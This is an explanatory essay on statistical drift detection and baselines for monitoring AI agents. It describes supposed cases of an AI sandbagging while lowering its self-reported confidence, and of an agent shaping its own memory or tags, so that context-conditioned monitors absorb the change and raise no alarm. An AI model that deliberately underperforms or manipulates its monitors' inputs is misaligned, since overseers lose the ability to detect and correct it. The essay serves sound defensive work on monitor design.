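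Delaying the updates is one way to make them safer. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, examined a rule that Capizzi and Masarotto had proposed two years earlier. The chart measures each observation's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the squares. It updates the baseline only when this sum is less than

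1.5 × d − 50,

where d is the number of observations since the last update. In a stable process the squares average about 1, so the first update comes after roughly 50/(1.5 − 1), or 100 observations. A lasting shift of half a standard deviation raises the average to 1.25 and delays the update to about observation 200. But a chart set to one false alarm in 500 points takes 202 points on average to detect a shift that small. In simulations of charts with one false alarm in 370 points, more than 60% updated their baselines on shifted data before they raised an alarm.

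### Baselines that depend on an agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions should behave differently after a month of work than it did when new, so a baseline from new agents would raise many false alarms. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) proposes a baseline that is "conditional on scenario class and accumulated state". The accumulated state is mainly the agent's memory.

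But the agent wrote much of that memory itself. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of activity at sea and hands it from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. Suppose it wrongly infers that some fishing boats are hostile and starts to track them closely. A baseline estimated from earlier runs with similar entries in memory would predict close tracking, so the monitor would raise no alarm. The memory is a mediator, like the tags the coding agent assigned to its own steps, but a false entry can affect every later session instead of a single step.

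Richard and colleagues warn that a recalibrated baseline can absorb slow degradation. They advise using adaptive thresholds to catch sudden changes quickly, alongside a validated fixed reference. One option they describe is a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the model, configuration and starting memory it had when testers certified it. Operators periodically replay a sample of live inputs through the twin and compare its behaviour with the live system's. Because both receive the same inputs, a change in workload affects both, and the remaining difference points to what the system has accumulated since certification.

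The twin needs extra computing, and somebody still has to interpret the differences, many of which will be useful learning. If the fielded system changes its priorities, it may have taken account of new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output can be the same either way. Testers can investigate by changing the memory while keeping the tools and environment fixed. To trace a behaviour to a particular memory entry, they also need a record of where each entry came from, which operators rarely keep. Freezing the fielded system's memory would avoid the problem, but the system could then no longer carry a current picture from one watch to the next.

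The proposal is based on a review of 240 testing practices. Richard and colleagues inferred these difficulties from how agents work and did not measure how often a memory-dependent baseline hides a real fault.

### Frozen baselines and their thresholds

A frozen baseline does not change as the agent's behaviour changes, but it preserves any misbehaviour already in the reference data. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a certification step for agents in financial firms. Their monitor converts the text of an agent's reasoning into numerical vectors and averages them over a set of approved runs. It then measures how far the average of the 100 most recent runs has moved from that reference. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 reference runs, and people must check at least 10% of those runs.

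Reviewing a random sample of the reference runs could miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 5 of 500 runs and reviewers read 50 chosen at random, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the five.

The alarm threshold also matters. Narayanan and Nagaraj gave seven of 17 simulated agents a large, sudden drift and compared two ways to set the threshold. The simpler method splits the reference runs into two halves and measures how far apart their averages typically fall. The lowest-risk agents need only 50 reference runs, so each half contains 25. Because smaller samples vary more, two averages of 25 runs differ by chance much more than an average of 50 and an average of 100, which is the comparison the monitor makes in use. The threshold therefore came out at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one drifting agent, AG-13, received only a mild flag for human review. With the correct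 threshold, the monitor flagged it for quarantine.

For the highest-risk agents, the same method made the threshold too strict, and the monitor flagged about 90% of healthy agents. AG-13's baseline had not moved in either case, so this was a calibration error, not forecast recovery. With the corrected thresholds, the monitor flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten healthy ones. However, the vectors were artificial, and the simulation did not include slow drift. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that their calibration may be too optimistic for autocorrelated data.

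One proposal is to suspend the agent, discard the old reference and build a new one when the underlying language model changes. This avoids alarms from harmless differences in how the models write, but it takes the agent out of service. The new reference, like any baseline fitted to a new version's first runs, is also only as good as the check on those runs, which the reviewers do in this case.

### Two baselines of different ages

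A company that wants a moving baseline can run a slower one beside it, because a baseline that adapts too quickly can keep a CUSUM chart from detecting a lasting shift. With the same allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 5 as before, a chart with a frozen baseline detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about ten days. With an exponentially weighted baseline and λ at 0.2, the errors are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, ignoring chance variation. Their excess over the allowance adds up to slightly less than 1, and the total then falls back towards zero without reaching the threshold. With λ at 0.02, the total passes 5 on day 13.

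Cumulative statistics therefore help only if the baseline moves slowly enough for deviations to build up. Giving the chart a head start, by setting its initial total partway to the limit, can speed up detection of a shift already present when monitoring begins. Tang found that a one-sided EWMA chart with a head start outperformed the conventional CUSUM on residuals with forecast recovery.

The slow baseline can also cause false alarms when a change is harmless. If users permanently bring more deployment work, a baseline with λ at 0.02 takes about five months to absorb 95% of the increase, and may trigger alarms for part of that time. Investigators can compare the two baselines to see whether a change is recent. If behaviour deviates greatly from the slow baseline but not from the fast one, the change began some time ago and has persisted.

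Charting the baseline itself is a safeguard that takes less work. Each forecast error moves an exponentially weighted baseline by λ times that error, so the baseline's total movement since the last review equals λ times the sum of the errors since then. The chart would show a rise in the expected count from 48 to 68 openings a day even if no single day triggered an alarm.

### When updating helps

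Many changes in workload are real and permanent, and a frozen baseline will keep raising alarms about them until someone replaces it. Updating the baseline also helps when the original sample was small, because a small sample gives imprecise estimates of the mean and the limits. Huberts and colleagues (2022) found that charts which began with only 50 observations could detect shifts faster after an update, even when the new data included shifted observations, because the gain in precision could outweigh the contamination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Shukla in which adaptive monitors detected goal drift, safety violations and two other kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did.

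The benefit is more dependable if people can keep bad data out. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated charts that updated after every sample. In some versions, operators could trace the cause of each alarm, find when the problem had started and remove the affected data. In others they could not, so the chart kept every sample that had not triggered an alarm. With 200 initial samples and occasional small shifts, the individuals chart raised an alarm on 2.8% of shifted samples when operators could trace the cause and 1.7% when they could not. The rate of false alarms rose from 0.27% to 0.44%.

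With only five initial samples, the chart without tracing raised alarms on 1.1% of shifted samples and 0.9% of normal ones, so an alarm was very weak evidence of a shift. The problem affected CUSUM charts less. With 200 initial samples, their detection rate fell only from 13% to 12%. For shifts of two standard deviations, tracing made almost no difference to any of the charts, because they caught most of the shifted samples before many could enter the baseline.

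The equivalent for an agent monitor is to require human approval before new sessions enter the reference data. The simulated operators stepped in only after an alarm, made no mistakes and could identify the first bad sample. Reviewers of agent logs would often have to approve updates without an alarm, and would have to read enough sessions to judge whether the agent's new behaviour suited its new work. If they approve updates as readily as users of Anthropic's coding agent approve permission prompts, baseline updates will in effect be automatic.

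## What does a drift detector ignore once context may vary?

A moving baseline absorbs almost any change that happens slowly enough. Instead, one can keep the reference data fixed and specify in advance which variables may change. A *drift detector*, which compares a batch of recent data with a reference batch, can then ignore changes that those variables explain. Cobb and Van Looveren built a general detector of this kind.

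### Three requirements

In the paper's example of day and night images, the detector should not raise an alarm if a night-time batch contains only wolves and owls, but it should if owls turn up in a daytime batch. An operator could handle this case by comparing night-time images only with other night-time images. That gets harder when the context is continuous or the new batch mixes contexts in unfamiliar proportions.

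Cobb and Van Looveren set three requirements:

- **D1:** The detector is "completely insensitive" to changes in the data that a change in the distribution of contexts can explain.
- **D2:** It is sensitive to changes that the distribution of contexts cannot explain.
- **D3:** It gives priority to contexts that are common in the new data.

Under D1, a change counts as explained whenever P(S | C) is the same as before, whatever made C change. So when the designers choose the context variable, before the detector has processed any records, they also decide which changes it will ignore.

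### From treatment effects to a p-value

The method comes from causal inference. When doctors choose which patients get a drug, researchers estimate its effect by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same covariates, such as age. Cobb and Van Looveren treat membership of the new batch as the treatment. Each record has an indicator Z, 0 for reference data and 1 for new data, and the detector tests whether S depends on Z among records with the same C.

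The analogy is imperfect because deployment may well change the context C, whereas a drug cannot change a patient's age. The detector's sampling scheme draws Z first, then C given Z, then S. If C changed because the system changed, C is a mediator, and the detector measures only the part of the effect that does not pass through C.

To compare two batches, the detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A function called a kernel, k, gives a high value to pairs of observations that resemble each other. The squared distance is

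MMD² = (average k within the reference batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k across the two).

For a yes-or-no score, with k equal to 1 when two observations match and 0 otherwise, this simplifies to 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two rates. In the invented coding-agent example, the rate at which the agent opens credentials rises from 2.45% to 8.25%, so the pooled distance is 2 × 0.058², or about 0.0067.

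The context-aware version adds a second kernel that measures how similar two contexts are. At each context, it calculates the distance mainly from records with similar contexts. It then averages these distances over a sample of contexts from the new data. The researchers set aside a quarter of the new records for this sample. In the coding agent example, the rates within tagged and untagged steps have not changed, so both distances and their average are zero. If the rate in tagged steps also rose from 30% to 33%, the distance there would be 0.0018. With a quarter of steps tagged, the average would be 0.00045.

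The last step is to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels "reference" and "new" at random and recalculates the distance each time. Here that would spread the night images evenly over both batches and erase a difference the detector is supposed to tolerate. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a record is new, given its context. If 80% of the night records are new, each night record gets the label "new" with probability 0.8 in every reshuffle. The p-value is the share of 100 reshuffles that give a larger distance than the real labels.

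### What the experiments tested

When only the context has changed, a sound detector's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cobb and Van Looveren measured the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one over 100 runs. Chance alone usually produces a gap between 0.05 and 0.15 with that many runs. After they halved the range of contexts, the gap was 0.09 for the context-aware detector and 0.96 for the pooled test, which raised a false alarm in almost every run.

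They also compared the detector with a simpler method that picks reference records so that their contexts match the new batch's. That method worked fairly well for a single numerical context but failed when the context was an image classifier's predictions over six classes. When all the new images came from one predicted class, its gap was 0.89, compared with 0.08 for the context-aware detector. In tests of real drift, they changed the kinds of image within one of the six classes. With 1,024 images, the context-aware detector scored 0.95 and the pooled test 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

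In all these runs the researchers defined a change in context as harmless, so any response to it counted as a false alarm. They placed all the drift that mattered within contexts. The results confirm that the detector does what D1 and D2 require, but they could not reveal an absorbed signal. A benchmark in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (2025) has the same limit because it creates artificial anomalies by altering a behavioural variable, such as the strength of a concrete sample, and leaves every context feature unchanged.

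### Four suggested contexts

Cobb and Van Looveren suggest four kinds of context. For each, the table gives one invented change that a detector would rightly ignore and one that it would wrongly ignore.

| Context | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Time, lighting or weather | Images darken at nightfall | Dirt on the lens darkens daytime images, and the detector estimates lighting from the images |
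| Shares of known subpopulations | A hospital admits more elderly patients in winter | A software fault loses most of one clinic's records |
| The model's predictions or uncertainty | A camera near a den photographs more foxes, and the model reports more foxes | Fraud triples, but each case resembles earlier fraud that the model recognised |
| Input features, with the correct labels as the score | More elderly patients arrive, so more patients have sepsis | Staff start using the model mainly for patients on whom it was always inaccurate |

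Small choices about how to measure context can matter as much as the choice of variable. Dirt on a camera lens darkens the images but doesn't change the clock, so a detector that used the time of day as context could still notice the darkening.

Subpopulations cause a similar problem when nobody has labelled which records belong to each. In one experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren inferred membership by clustering the same kind of data they tested for drift. A record that drifts far enough may then look like an ordinary member of another cluster, so that a change in behaviour looks like a change in the clusters' shares of the data. The detector still worked well, scoring about 0.95 when one cluster moved by a full standard deviation and the samples were large.

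The fourth context depends on labels, which operators often lack. Researchers call a change in the relation between inputs and labels *real drift*, and a change in the inputs alone *virtual drift*. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector without labels can find virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone. According to Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that track a model's errors attribute every alarm to real drift, even when only the inputs have changed. Oda proposes a monitor that calculates a separate statistic for each kind of drift, so every alarm specifies the kind. An operator who uses both statistics keeps the evidence that a purely conditional test discards, much as a company would by charting the frequency of its agent's tags.

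### The system's own outputs as context

Conditioning on predictions is reasonable for an image classifier. If the model classifies more images as dogs, and they look like the images it classified as dogs before, there are probably more dogs. If they look different, the inputs may include a new kind of object. Conditioning on uncertainty works similarly. A rise in familiar but inherently ambiguous inputs is often harmless, while uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs is more worrying.

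This arrangement can even expose some faults in the model. The detector scores the model's input and uses the model's output as context, so if an update makes the classifier label cats as dogs, the images labelled "dog" will change and the detector can raise an alarm.

Ignoring changes that the context explains becomes dangerous when the score measures the system's own performance or conduct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and reports its confidence in each answer. In the reference run, it reports high confidence on 800 questions and gets 95% of them right, and reports low confidence on 200 and gets 40% right, for a total of 840 correct answers. A later version starts sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and also reports low confidence more often. It now reports high confidence on 300 questions and low confidence on 700, with the same accuracy at each level, so it gets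 285 + 280 = 565 right. A baseline conditioned on confidence predicts 565 correct answers, so the monitor raises no alarm even though accuracy has fallen by 27.5 percentage points.

Harder questions could have produced the same figures, but the evaluators could rule that out by asking the same questions again.

Ship monitoring relies on self-reports too. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses the type and status that each vessel declares. In one of its examples, a fishing vessel reports being under way using its engine while its movements suggest that it is fishing, which is suspicious. But if a crew loitered for some other reason and declared that it was fishing, the detector would receive a status consistent with the vessel's movements.

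Another approach conditions only on the parts of a system that appear healthy. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds past periods in which the apparently normal sensors gave similar readings, and compares the suspect sensors' current readings with their readings from those periods. This located the faulty sensor more cleanly than a comparison with random normal periods. But the method depends on first judging which sensors are normal, and a fault that subtly affected one of those would distort the baseline.

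### Adapting to mild shifts

Cobb and Van Looveren's detector tests one batch at a time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors a prediction model continuously, with the model's inputs as the context and its prediction errors as the score. Its example is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If more young adults arrive, prediction becomes easier and nobody needs an alarm. But the tool may fail if patients are much older than those in the reference data, or if a new microbe is especially severe in children.

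For each new patient, the monitor calculates a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of reference cases with a larger prediction error. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the mix of patients changes, the monitor weights each reference case by

w(x) = (how common input x is now) / (how common it was in the reference data).

If young adults are three times as common as before, each young adult in the reference data counts three times. The detector then compares the model's error on the new patient with the errors the model would have made on the new mix of patients.

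To accumulate evidence, the monitor places imaginary bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. It starts with one unit of money. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 increases it by 45% and one of 0.95 reduces it by 45%. If the p-values are evenly spread and independent, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. An ordinary control chart, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would take the money past 100 units. In practice the monitor spreads its money over several bets, because nobody knows in advance what a failure will look like.

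A second monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to estimate the weights, using a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too severely for it to adapt. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

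The 1% guarantee requires that each observation depend at most on which values came before it, not on their order. Early versions of the paper left out this assumption, and Prinster and colleagues added it in a 2026 revision. In their counterexample, a bettor could expect to gain about 8% on a bet even though nothing was wrong. Their input-shift test meets the requirement because it assumes independent observations, but data from an agent that carries notes from one session to the next might not meet it.

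One experiment shifted the test records in US medical spending data towards younger, better-educated patients. A version of WATCH without weights raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted. WATCH also narrowed its prediction intervals, which still missed the true value no more often than the 10% target allowed. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took 116 observations on average to detect it, compared with 115 for the unweighted version, so adapting barely delayed detection here. A method that tracked how often the intervals missed took 537.

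Results were more mixed in tests on corrupted images. With mildly corrupted photographs, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the unweighted version, but it missed slightly more real problems (6.6 versus 5.9). With the most severe corruption, it missed fewer (0.9 versus 1.2).

### Who decides what counts as mild?

Prinster and colleagues accept that the boundary between mild and extreme shifts can be gradual and "sometimes user-driven", but deny that it is arbitrary. They call a shift benign if the model's prediction intervals still contain the right answer as often as they should and stay narrow enough to be useful.

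That definition concerns the reliability of predictions. If a clinic stopped sending its sickest patients to the hospital, the sepsis tool might predict just as reliably for everyone else, and WATCH would then classify the change as benign. The input monitor could detect the change, but it is used to start the adaptation and help explain later alarms.

Whether a shift counts as mild or harmful also depends on technical choices. In a test with synthetic data, Prinster and colleagues estimated the weights for the same shift in two ways. With a simple logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new, WATCH failed to adapt and raised an alarm. With a neural network, it adapted and raised no alarm. A moderate shift can also become mild over time, once the estimator has enough data.

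This is sensible if the aim is to keep a prediction model accurate. It is risky if the inputs include material that an agent chose to read or create, because a more capable estimator will then discount more of the changes that result from the agent's own choices. Engineers may see the choice of estimator as a matter of statistical efficiency, but it also affects which changes the detector reports.

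### Letting an algorithm choose the context

Often nobody knows which variable to condition on. King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, automate the choice. Their motivation is a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between the context averages.

A large data transfer is normal for a user who runs backups but suspicious for a database administrator. Conditioning on the user removes the variation between users, so smaller deviations stand out.

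Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. Records that it reconstructs badly count as anomalies. To choose a context, the algorithm tries each feature, and also tries using no context. For each option, it trains the network for one pass through the data and measures the loss on separate validation records, all of them normal. It then picks whichever option gives the lowest loss. The table compares the results with those for the best possible context, on the same scale as before.

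| Dataset | No context | Chosen context | Result | Best context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.654 | Loan | 0.687 | Education | 0.695 |
| BETH (cybersecurity) | 0.996 | None | 0.996 | Number of arguments | 0.997 |
| Census | 0.676 | Detailed occupation | 0.743 | Detailed occupation | 0.743 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.702 | Husband's education | 0.751 | Contraceptive method | 0.787 |
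| KDD (network intrusion) | 0.674 | Guest login | 0.639 | Service | 0.872 |
| LANL (computer logs) | 0.999 | Logon ID | 0.999 | Authentication package | 1.000 |
| Solar flares | 0.678 | C-class flares | 0.895 | X-class flares | 0.906 |
| Spotify songs | 0.697 | Loudness | 0.665 | Valence | 0.711 |
| Average | 0.760 | | 0.797 | | 0.839 |

The chosen context improved detection on four datasets, made no visible difference on two and reduced it on two. The KDD result is uncertain, because King and colleagues elsewhere report that the algorithm chose no context for that dataset and scored 0.674. The algorithm found the best context only for the census data. The "best" column is also optimistic, because the researchers picked those features by their results on labelled anomalies, which an operator looking for unknown misbehaviour would not have.

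The largest gain was on the solar-flare dataset, where the chosen context was the number of flares of one class that a region of the sun produced. That count is part of the region's behaviour, so a context can be useful without being an outside cause. Conditioning on one symptom can help if an anomaly disturbs that symptom's usual relation to the others, but it hides the anomaly if all the symptoms move together in the usual way.

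Validation loss cannot tell a designer which of these will happen. King and colleagues compare candidates by their joint loss,

−log P(Y, C) = −log P(Y | C) − log P(C),

where Y stands for all the features other than the context. Including P(C) makes the candidates comparable, but a perfect model would have the same joint loss whichever feature served as the context, because each choice is only a different way to factor the same distribution. In the coding agent's reference month, 1.5% of steps both had the authentication tag and opened credentials. That is 0.05 × 0.30 with the tag as context, and 0.0245 × 0.612 with the opening as context. Differences in the measured loss therefore reflect how easily the network learns each version in one pass, and say nothing about what causes what.

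Ranking by P(Y | C) alone would be worse for a monitor because it would favour consequences of the behaviour, such as the operating system's audit records.

The validation records are also all normal, so they don't show how a feature responds to misbehaviour. Tags assigned by users and tags assigned by the agent can have identical losses until the agent starts to misuse them. *Out of Context* (2026) lists the causal relations between context and signal, and how anomalies pass between them, among the field's open questions. In the meantime, designers can reduce the risk by removing every feature that the monitored system can write or influence before the algorithm ranks the candidates.

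## Does conditioning make a detector more or less sensitive?

Conditioning can make a detector more or less sensitive. It removes ordinary variation from the behaviour score, but it may also absorb part of a real change. The net effect depends on the size of both, and past data show only how much ordinary variation it removes.

### Less noise

In 1969 Mandel proposed a control chart for the hours worked in post offices. Hours rise and fall with the volume of mail, so the chart plotted the difference between each office's actual hours and the hours that a regression on mail volume predicted.

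Suppose the score S has a standard deviation of σ in the reference data, and the context C explains a share R² of its variance. The differences from the prediction, or residuals, then have a standard deviation of only

σ√(1 − R²).

A fault that adds δ to S without changing C also adds δ to the residual. The residual is less noisy than S, so the fault's size relative to the noise rises from δ/σ to δ/(σ√(1 − R²)), and a chart detects it sooner.

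Hauck, Runger and Montgomery (1999), in *Multivariate statistical process monitoring and diagnosis with grouped regression-adjusted variables*, use a textbook example in which the fineness, length and strength of raw cotton fibres explain about 75% of the variation in the strength of the finished yarn. The residual is the yarn's actual strength minus the strength predicted from the fibres. If a spinning fault weakens the yarn by one standard deviation while the fibres stay normal, the residual falls by two of its own standard deviations. With three-sigma limits, a chart of the residuals raises an alarm after about 6 pieces on average, while a chart of yarn strength alone takes 44.

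The statistician Hawkins developed charts that adjust each variable for all the others. In 1993 he described them as "particularly effective" if only one variable is likely to shift. That condition matters because the variables used for the adjustment then stay where they were.

R² also depends on what the monitor counts. In the first coding-agent example, the kind of work (editing or deployment) explains only about 13% of the variation between single sessions, so conditioning on it would make a fault 7% larger relative to the noise. If the monitor instead counts openings per month, and the number of deployment sessions varies by about 100 from month to month, the kind of work explains about 90% of the variation in the monthly count. Conditioning then makes a fault about three times as large relative to the noise.

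### When the context moves too

Now suppose that a fault changes C as well as S, and that the baseline attributes a fraction a of the shift to C. Only (1 − a)δ remains in the residual. Compared with a pooled monitor, sensitivity changes by the factor

(1 − a) / √(1 − R²).

The amount of data needed to detect a lasting shift is inversely proportional to the square of that factor. The table gives results for R² = 0.75. The last column shows the average wait for an alarm on a three-sigma chart when the full shift is one standard deviation of S.

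| Fraction absorbed, a | Sensitivity relative to pooled | Data needed relative to pooled | Points before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | No amount is enough | 370 (false alarms only) |

A context variable that absorbs 30% of the shift is still useful here because it halves the noise. With one that absorbs 80%, the monitor needs about six times as much data as it would without context. The break-even point is a = 1 − √(1 − R²), which is 0.5 in this case but only 0.13 when R² is 0.25. A weak predictor is therefore useful only if the fault barely affects it.

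Conditioning on a strong predictor can still make a detector less sensitive. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.87, so each explains about 75% of the other's variance, and a fault raises both by one standard deviation. Adjusting one for the other removes 87% of its shift and cuts sensitivity to the fault to about a quarter of its unadjusted level. Charts like Hawkins's do worse when highly correlated variables shift in the same direction.

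We can estimate R² from the reference data because it describes how S and C vary together in normal operation, but we cannot estimate a, which describes how C responds to a fault that has not happened yet. The value of a also depends on the fault. In the cotton data, a spinning fault does not change the fibres, so a is 0. If the mill loads poor fibres, the yarn weakens by the amount the regression predicts, so a is 1. R² is 0.75 in both cases.

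Hauck and colleagues deal with this by charting the fibres as well as the adjusted yarn. They compare this with a single chart that combines all the measurements, including a yarn-stretch variable they invented for the example. With both schemes set to one false alarm in 200 pieces, the separate charts detect a spinning fault after 8.4 pieces on average, and the combined chart after 10.9. For a fibre fault, the averages are 33 and 31 pieces. Monitoring the context separately therefore loses little sensitivity here, and an alarm also indicates which stage went wrong.

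### Why a guarantee against false alarms can remove all power

These calculations assume that the operators know how S normally depends on C. Having to learn this from data raises a more basic problem. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) considered tests of whether two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed. For a monitor, the two variables are the score and the label "reference" or "new", and the third is the context.

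They considered tests that keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level, say 5%, for every distribution in which nothing has changed within contexts. They proved that if the context is continuous, such as a duration, any such test also detects a real change at most 5% of the time, whatever the change and however many records there are. The test is therefore no better at detecting changes than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

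Their proof treats the label as random, whereas a monitor usually compares two batches of fixed size. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) reached the same conclusion for fixed batch sizes in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, first released in 2024.

The proof works by hiding the score S in the context C. Suppose C is the length of a session, and an agent has begun to open credentials more often in sessions of every length. Now suppose a second agent has almost the same records, except that in both batches a digit far past the decimal point in each session's length is 1 if the agent opened credentials and 0 if it did not. For the second agent, the exact length determines S, so P(S | C) has not changed and any alarm is false.

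The records of the two agents differ by less than a billionth of a second, so any test will raise alarms at nearly the same rate for both. A test that rarely raises a false alarm for the second agent will also rarely detect the real change in the first. The hidden digit acts like a perfect audit record of openings, and conditioning on it removes the whole signal.

A pooled test does not have this problem, because operators can calibrate it by shuffling the labels across all the records. A context with two values also avoids it, because operators can run a separate test for each value. But a context made up of distinct categories can still have the problem. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the difficulty depends on how often the same context recurs. If 1,000 sessions are spread evenly over a million possible contexts, there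 is only about a 39% chance that at least two sessions share a context.

### Assumptions that restore power

The usual remedy is to assume that behaviour changes smoothly with context, which rules out hidden digits. A monitor can then treat sessions of 300 and 301 seconds as equally long. Kim and colleagues group similar contexts into bins and shuffle the labels within each bin. Narrow bins control false alarms better, but each contains fewer records, so the test loses power. Their test can reduce this trade-off by shuffling within narrow bins and measuring the difference between batches over wider ones.

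In a follow-up with the same main title, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) found that bins of just two neighbouring records can work well under smoothness assumptions. The test also remains approximately valid if only one of the two relationships is smooth, which for a monitor means that either the agent's behaviour or the proportion of new records changes slowly with context.

Another remedy is to know one of the relationships in advance. A company might randomly assign each incoming request to the old or new version of an agent, using odds it sets for each kind of request. It can then reshuffle the version labels using the same odds. This works only if C was fixed before the assignment.

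Lee and colleagues propose two more methods. The first converts any test of conditional independence into a test that compares two batches. The second reweights one batch so that its mix of contexts matches the other's, much as WATCH does for hospital patients. Both still need assumptions, the first about the chosen test and the second about how accurately the operators can estimate the weights.

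Shah and Peters' method uses two regressions to predict the score and the label separately from the context. The test multiplies the two prediction errors for each record and averages the products. This average should be near zero if nothing has changed within contexts. Neither regression has to be very accurate, but the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Choosing the regression method therefore requires knowledge of the system being monitored.

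### Errors in the baseline

In real logs, an agent's behaviour is rarely hidden in a distant decimal place. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that ordinary estimation errors better explain why these tests fail. If the two regressions are wrong in the same contexts, their errors can look like a relationship between the score and the label.

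In one simulation, He and colleagues used 200 records to fit the regressions and another 200 for the test, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 21% when both variables depended on the same feature of the context and 10% when they depended on different features. Fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve the problem.

Collecting more test data can make false alarms more likely if the baseline is slightly wrong. Suppose a baseline for the coding agent underestimates the normal rate of openings by half a percentage point. In 1,000 sessions, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the error hardly matters. In 100,000 sessions, the standard deviation is only about 0.07 points, and the same error is more than seven standard deviations. A company that gathers more logs without improving its baseline will eventually get an alarm from an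 agent that has not changed.

Some changes can also be detected only by comparing particular contexts. An agent might open more credentials than before in short sessions and fewer in long ones, so the differences cancel in the average. He and colleagues show that a test can find such patterns if it compares contexts at the right scale. They chose the scale that maximised the test's estimated power. False alarms stayed under control with 1,000 records for fitting, but with 200 the procedure tended to favour scales at which the regressions' errors looked like a real effect.

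They saw a similar sensitivity when they tested whether one region of a face in a photograph helps a model predict age when it already has the rest of the face. With a network already trained on other images, they found no clear evidence that it did. When they trained the same network from scratch, its predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region, so the test was more likely to indicate an effect.

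### How quickly the reference data run out

Designers can add context variables to try to avoid absorbed signal and false alarms, but each variable divides the reference data further. The table shows how 1,000 reference sessions divide if every combination of contexts, or cell, is equally common.

| Context variables | Cells | Reference sessions per cell | New sessions with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
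| Kind of work (2) | 2 | 500 | 0% |
| Kind of work and team (10) | 20 | 50 | 0% |
| The same, with hour of day (24) | 480 | 2.1 | 12% |
| The same, with programming language (8) | 3,840 | 0.26 | 77% |

With four ordinary variables, about three-quarters of new sessions have no match in the reference data, even though the workload hasn't changed. Real sessions cluster in common combinations of their values, so fewer would lack a match, but more cells would be empty.

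A cell with some data may still be useless. If the agent opens credentials in 4.8% of sessions, a cell with two reference sessions has a 91% chance of containing no openings. The cell's baseline would then be zero, and the first legitimate opening would look impossible.

With continuous variables, the equivalent problem is that new records fall outside the range of the old ones. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from severe sepsis, includes a simulation of two groups with identical distributions. As the number of variables grew, far fewer individuals fell within the other group's range, where researchers can interpolate rather than extrapolate.

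Statisticians who estimate treatment effects face the same conflict. Adding variables makes them more likely to have accounted for every legitimate difference between two groups, but also makes it easier to predict who belongs to which group. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that, unless the variables are strongly correlated, the overlap requirement forces the difference between the groups' means, averaged across the variables, to approach zero as the number of variables grows.

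Their analysis also suggests that operators check whether a classifier can distinguish new sessions from old ones by context alone. If it is right 99% of the time, some contexts must occur almost entirely in new sessions or almost entirely in old ones, and the monitor has little basis for comparing behaviour in them.

### Reporting an unfamiliar context

Suppose 60 of this month's 1,000 sessions are database migrations, which the agent has never done before, and it opens credentials in 12 of them. A monitor that uses the overall rate of 4.8% as its baseline predicts about three openings and raises an alarm. If it uses the 20% rate for deployment work instead, it predicts 12 and raises no alarm. We can't tell from the reference data which baseline is right. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that when one group never occurs in a context, it is hard even to say what the missing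 outcome would mean.

A statistical model can fill the gap using data from similar work, but its prediction then depends on the assumption that migrations resemble that work. Dropping the 60 sessions avoids this assumption, but then the monitor can't report anything about the agent's newest activity.

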